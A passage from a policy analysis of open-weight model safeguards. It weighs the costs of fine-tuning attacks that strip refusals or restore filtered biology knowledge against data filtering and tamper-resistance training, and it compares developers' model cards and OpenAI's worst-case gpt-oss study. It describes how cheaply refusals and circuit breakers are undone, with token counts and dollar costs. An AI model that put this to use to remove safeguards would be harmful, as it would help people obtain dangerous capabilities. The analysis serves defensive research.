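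A budget counted in training steps also doesn't cover attacks that need no fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav), found some defended models vulnerable to such attacks. Kuo and colleagues propose adding one of these attacks to the defence's own training, and report that this lowers attack success rates by 10% to 20%. For models that this repair doesn't protect, the cost of fine-tuning may be irrelevant.

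### Does the data cost more than the computation?

O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that, although computation is cheap, an attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge may find it hard to get suitable text. Their attack used $42 of computation and part of the WMDP material, which had cost more than $200,000 in total. They suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert input. Text that is itself dangerous could be even harder to assemble.

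More computation can't fully make up for a shortage of text. The attack's 305 million tokens already included two passes through the collection. An attacker who spent ten times as much on computation without finding new papers would go through the same ones twenty times, and each pass would probably add less. Nobody has published a test of how the success of such an attack depends on the amount and quality of the data, and O'Brien and colleagues leave this question to future work.

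The data could cost an attacker less than $200,000. The WMDP biology texts are published papers, so much of the experts' work was choosing them. Part of the money also paid for test questions, though an attacker would need some way to check the model's answers too. Attackers can also share the data once one of them has paid for it, just as developers can share the labels for a filter. Requiring an application for access to the WMDP biology collection helps, but one leaked copy of a more dangerous collection would remove most of the cost for later attackers.

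The argument also doesn't apply to refusals. If a model already knows the dangerous material, an attacker needs only examples of compliance to make it answer, and these are easy to find. The 9,000 examples that Zloczower and colleagues used are public, and 64 were enough for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Undoing circuit breaking didn't even take examples of compliance, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough. The data bottleneck therefore strengthens the case for filtering pretraining data, but adds almost nothing to the case for defences that leave the knowledge in the model.

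### Which attackers does a given budget deter?

At the price used above, a budget for computation buys the following on the 6.86-billion-parameter model. The budgets are illustrative.

| Budget | Attacks of 305 million tokens | Share of the pretraining computation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 24 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 240 | 9% |
| $105,000 | 2,500 | 100% |

**Casual users** could afford most of the attacks described here, but many don't know how to fine-tune a model or have no reason to learn. Ordinary refusal training already stops these users, so a stronger safeguard adds little unless it also stops the more skilled people who upload tampered copies.

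**Hobbyists** can fine-tune models and share the results. A group could easily spend $1,000, enough for 24 full-length attacks on the filtered model or several hundred short ones on a model trained only to refuse. No current tamper-resistance training reliably withstands that many attempts. Hobbyists who want a model that swears or writes violent fiction also don't need expert data.

Filtering looks most useful against small groups that are planning serious harm and have money but no scientists. They can pay for the processors, but they would struggle to choose thousands of specialist papers or to tell whether the tampered model was giving correct answers. Recruiting an expert who can do both weakens the safeguard, but it also reduces the group's need for the model.

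**Companies and well-funded organisations** could hire experts and run hundreds of attacks. A safeguard might delay them for weeks or make them more likely to attract attention, but the cost alone probably wouldn't stop them.

States have their own laboratories and can train their own models. It's hard to see how a safeguard in the weights of someone else's model could deter a government determined to get the same abilities.

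These categories are a judgement, because nobody has tested the defences on real groups of attackers. Even the hobbyists can pay for the computation, so the groups differ more in skill and access to expert text than in whether they can afford an attack.

### The upper limit on useful resistance

An attacker can train a new model without safeguards instead of tampering with an existing one, so developers gain nothing by raising the cost of tampering above the cost of training. If a new model costs $105,000 to train, for example, raising the cost of tampering from $200,000 to $2 million doesn't help.

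The ceiling applies to data costs as well. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* learned its biology from public text, without a collection chosen by experts. So an attacker who would have to pay $200,000 for expert data could instead train an unfiltered model of the same size for about $105,000 in computation, excluding staff and failed runs. In this case the attacker wouldn't need to train one, because O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered model for research, and more capable open models of similar size already existed.

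Current defences are nowhere near the ceiling. If an attack uses T tokens and pretraining used D, the attack's share of the pretraining computation is:

6PT ÷ 6PD = T ÷ D

For 305 million tokens in the test and 550 billion in pretraining, this is about 0.06%. The 0.04% above is lower because it uses the measured cost of pretraining, which was higher than 6PD. To make an attacker spend 1% of the pretraining computation, a safeguard would have to withstand training on 5.5 billion tokens, which is 18 times as many as in the test and equal to 36 passes through the WMDP biology collection.

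This formula depends on the amount of pretraining text but not on the model's size, which cancels out. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, pretraining would cost about $21 million at the same price. An attack of 305 million tokens would cost about $430, or 0.002% of the pretraining computation. A safeguard that always took the same number of tokens to remove would therefore fall further below the ceiling as developers trained on more text. Expert data at $200,000 would be a large part of the attacker's bill but only about 1% of the cost of a new model.

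The ceiling also drops when someone releases a comparable model without safeguards, because an attacker will take the cheapest route to the same ability. A developer's spending on resistance can therefore suddenly lose most of its value, even if the safeguard has no flaw. The ceiling could rise if governments became able to detect and stop large training runs, because an attacker who could afford to train a new model might then be unable to do so in secret.

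## Which safeguards do open-weight developers pay for, and why?

OpenAI, Meta and Xiaomi report safety training for their open-weight models, but attackers can undo most of it cheaply. OpenAI also reports filtering its pretraining data and attacking its own model before release. DeepSeek describes none of these steps in its latest model card, and Mistral AI has said that many of its open models aren't tuned for safety at all. Computing costs explain little of this difference, because even a large developer could filter its data for a tiny fraction of its training costs. A developer has more reason to worry about expert labour, benchmark scores and customers who want to fine-tune the model, especially since most of the benefit of safeguards goes to other people.

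### What developers report

The table compares the model cards for OpenAI's gpt-oss models (August 2025), DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and Meta's Muse Glimmer (August 2026).

| Step before release | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out dangerous subjects | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Refusal or other safety training | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
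| Testing for dangerous biology skills | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Testing after adversarial fine-tuning | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tamper-resistance training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. This avoided much of the preparation that accounted for most of the filtering compute in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks.

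Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalises violations of Meta's policies. Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, but inferred its cyber risk from the fact that it is weaker than Muse Spark, the larger model whose outputs Meta used to train it. Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails around Muse Glimmer, but this is up to the user because the model is designed to work without a cloud service or a network connection.

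Meta handles its hosted models differently. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing a version of Muse Spark inside the Meta AI service partly by citing several layers of safeguards.

The technical report for DeepSeek V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, describes filtering web pages to remove automatically generated and templated text (DeepSeek, 2026). This improves the quality of the data but doesn't target dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise counts data curation in its survey of popular open-weight models only if the purpose is safety. DeepSeek V4's model card covers copyright and the removal of personal information but describes no refusal training or safety tests (DeepSeek, 2026).

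Mistral AI states in its documentation page *Model weights* that its open models are "not tuned for safety" because it wants users to test and refine their own moderation. The page is undated and lists older models such as Mistral 7B and Mixtral, but not Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on that model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

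Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained separate specialist models for its MiMo-V2.5-Pro, including one for safety, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. But Xiaomi also released the base model, which hasn't had this later training, so an attacker can start from it and has no refusal training to remove. Mistral publishes base models too. Safety training on the chat version still protects ordinary users from harmful answers, but only a safeguard applied during pretraining would also be in the base model.

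### "Not reported" and "not done"

Mistral's statement is clear evidence that it chose not to build a safeguard. DeepSeek's silence is weaker evidence, because the company may have trained V4 to refuse some requests and left this out of the model card, just as Meta may have filtered its data without mentioning it.

Outsiders can check some of these steps. Anyone can send harmful requests to a downloaded model and count the refusals, or fine-tune it and see how long the refusals last. A data filter is harder to detect, but test scores provide some evidence. Muse Glimmer scores 86.5% on the biology part of WMDP, while the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues. So if Meta did filter its data, the filter doesn't seem to have removed much of what WMDP measures. The score isn't conclusive, because the questions are partly guessable and a model that reasons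 at length may work out some of the answers.

Tests are the hardest to check from outside, because a developer can attack its own model in private and never publish the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would make missing results easier to notice. A developer would state whether its tests had confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, how much effort this takes, and whether it repeated its safety tests after later training. An empty box would still be ambiguous, but a customer would know what to ask the developer.

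### OpenAI paid to measure the worst case

OpenAI's main extra expense was for a measurement. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company released it. They worked in three areas:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. With a little tuning of the settings, it kept its general abilities.
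- **Biology.** They trained it to answer biology questions while browsing the web, using public tests, expert data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text.

The simulated attacker has technical skill, good training software and a large computing budget, for example a seven-figure sum in dollars. That is at least 20,000 times the $42 of computation estimated for one attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. It is also close to the cost of training a model from scratch, beyond which more resistance to tampering would be of little use. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, or about $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker can't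 train such a model from scratch, but at the upper end of that budget range the obstacle would be expertise more than computation.

OpenAI compared the tampered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the tampered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

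Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. This weakens the case for data filtering, because a filtered model can still use dangerous text it finds online.

Training on the cybersecurity challenges made little difference. The model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools. A newer model with better general skills could do much better after the same training, so a 2025 result for gpt-oss can't replace a test of a 2026 model.

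#### Did the data filter help?

The study also offers a rough check on OpenAI's data filtering. For its open-weight model, OpenAI had removed hazardous documents and cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. It made no such cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found that they did about equally well on biology.

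Halving the biology data therefore seems to have had little effect. This is weaker evidence about removing hazardous documents altogether, because the main known difference between the models was the halving, and a model trained on half as many biology papers can still learn a lot of biology.

#### What the study bought

The study informed a single decision, whether OpenAI should release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. A worse result could have led OpenAI to keep them private. The study did not make the released weights any harder to tamper with, but such information can be very useful to a developer that has no safeguard able to withstand a skilled attacker.

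The measurement is also probably too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. They also think that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out could have improved it further, but they didn't try this.

OpenAI did pay for some outside review. Three groups made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, it added training data on fixing laboratory protocols and a new test whose answers weren't online.

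Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small steps can add up when each developer compares its release only with existing open models. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" threshold, and they list tamper resistance among the methods developers may then need. They therefore treat the measurement as a stopgap.

### Who pays and who benefits

The cost of computation is a poor explanation for the missing filters. DeepSeek trained the largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6PD rule if P counts only the parameters used for each token. Scaling the *Deep Ignorance* filter to that much text would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 0.05% as much. At the price used in earlier sections, the filter's computation would cost about $16,000 and the training about $33 million.

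Expert labels and discarded text are probably the larger costs of filtering training data. DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when collecting long documents, and a filter based on a list of biology terms would flag many of them.

The developer also receives only a small part of the benefit. Let C be the full cost of a safeguard to the developer, H the expected harm that it prevents, and a the share of that harm that would otherwise fall on the developer. Then:

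- the safeguard is worthwhile for society if H > C;
- it is worthwhile for the developer only if aH > C.

Suppose the filter costs $216,000, including $200,000 for expert labels, and prevents $5 million of expected harm, 1% of which would fall on the developer. (The harm and the share are invented for illustration.) The developer would spend $216,000 to save itself $50,000. The filter would save it money only if it bore more than about 4.3% of the harm.

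Any loss of capability raises C, and competition makes even small losses damaging. Meta compares Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Muse Glimmer scores 83.5%, Google's model 85.7% and Alibaba's 84.2%. TAR's milder setting lowered the score on a general exam by 4.8 points, and a similar loss on GPQA Diamond would leave Muse Glimmer well behind both rivals.

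Customers also want models they can change. Mistral AI's announcement *Mistral Small 4* describes that open model as "ideal for fine-tuning and specialization". The company also sells this work, and in *Mistral 3* it offers to fine-tune or fully adapt its models for organisations. Xiaomi's licence lets users train MiMo further without asking permission. A developer with this kind of business has a strong reason to avoid any defence that makes ordinary fine-tuning less reliable, as PATCHER seemed to do for school maths.

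A data filter fits this business better, because a bank or a law firm can fine-tune a filtered model normally and will probably never need the missing virology. A vaccine company might need it, and would then need an unfiltered version.

Meta was also well placed to try the distillation method of Lee and colleagues, because it was already paying to train Muse Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark. But it doesn't report suppressing any dangerous knowledge in Muse Spark first.

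### Reasons to pay more, and reasons to release anyway

Liability would raise a, the developer's share of the harm. If courts made developers pay for damage done with tampered models, a $216,000 filter that had looked like a waste of money could become worth buying. But a victim might struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, or that the attacker couldn't have done the same with another one. Liability may therefore give developers the most reason to pay for safeguards against harms that leave clear evidence of the model involved.

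Concern for reputation can lead developers to pay for safeguards even without a court case. A company that sells a popular chatbot has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous group that uploads weights. This may partly explain why OpenAI and Meta report more than DeepSeek does, although there are too few companies to separate the effect of reputation from other causes.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls directly for safeguards that suit the way a developer releases its model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A filter on the developer's own server would be a poor fit for an open release, and ordinary refusal training does badly against such attacks.

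The second condition is hard to apply unless the rule also sets an attack budget. Otherwise, a developer could cite Booster's success against a short, weak attack as evidence of compliance, and a critic could dispute this by pointing to its failure against a full-strength one.

There are also good arguments for accepting some risk. OpenAI points out that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service. It also chose not to train the gpt-oss models' written reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that outside researchers could study whether it reveals misbehaviour. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

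These arguments support releasing weights, but they do little to justify skipping a cheap safeguard. A hospital gets nearly the same benefit from a model that knows little about weaponising viruses. The competitive argument is stronger against TAR and similar methods, because a noticeably worse American model could push users towards a Chinese one with fewer reported safeguards.

### How soon do capabilities lose their runtime checks?

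A provider can put classifiers around a closed model as soon as it becomes dangerous, but the protection lasts only until an open model can do the same things. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. DeepSeek reports that its V4 model falls slightly short of the best closed models on reasoning tests and trails them by roughly 3 to 6 months.

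If a closed model first showed a dangerous skill in January, an open model might have it by about May. Training gpt-oss-120b would take almost three months on 1,000 H100s, and a data filter has to be ready before training starts. The open model may therefore already be in training when the closed model first shows the skill, so developers who want to filter have to predict which subjects will become dangerous.

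The gap may be longer for biological weapons. Both estimates are of general ability, and DeepSeek's is specifically about reasoning. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, and DeepSeek says V4 still trails Google's best model in such knowledge. Large models like V4 also need expensive hardware, so many people couldn't run them at home.

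Even so, the trend is worrying. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, which required stronger safeguards. Nine months later, DeepSeek released V4 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests. V4's model card includes no biology test, so readers can't tell from it whether the model has crossed the same threshold.
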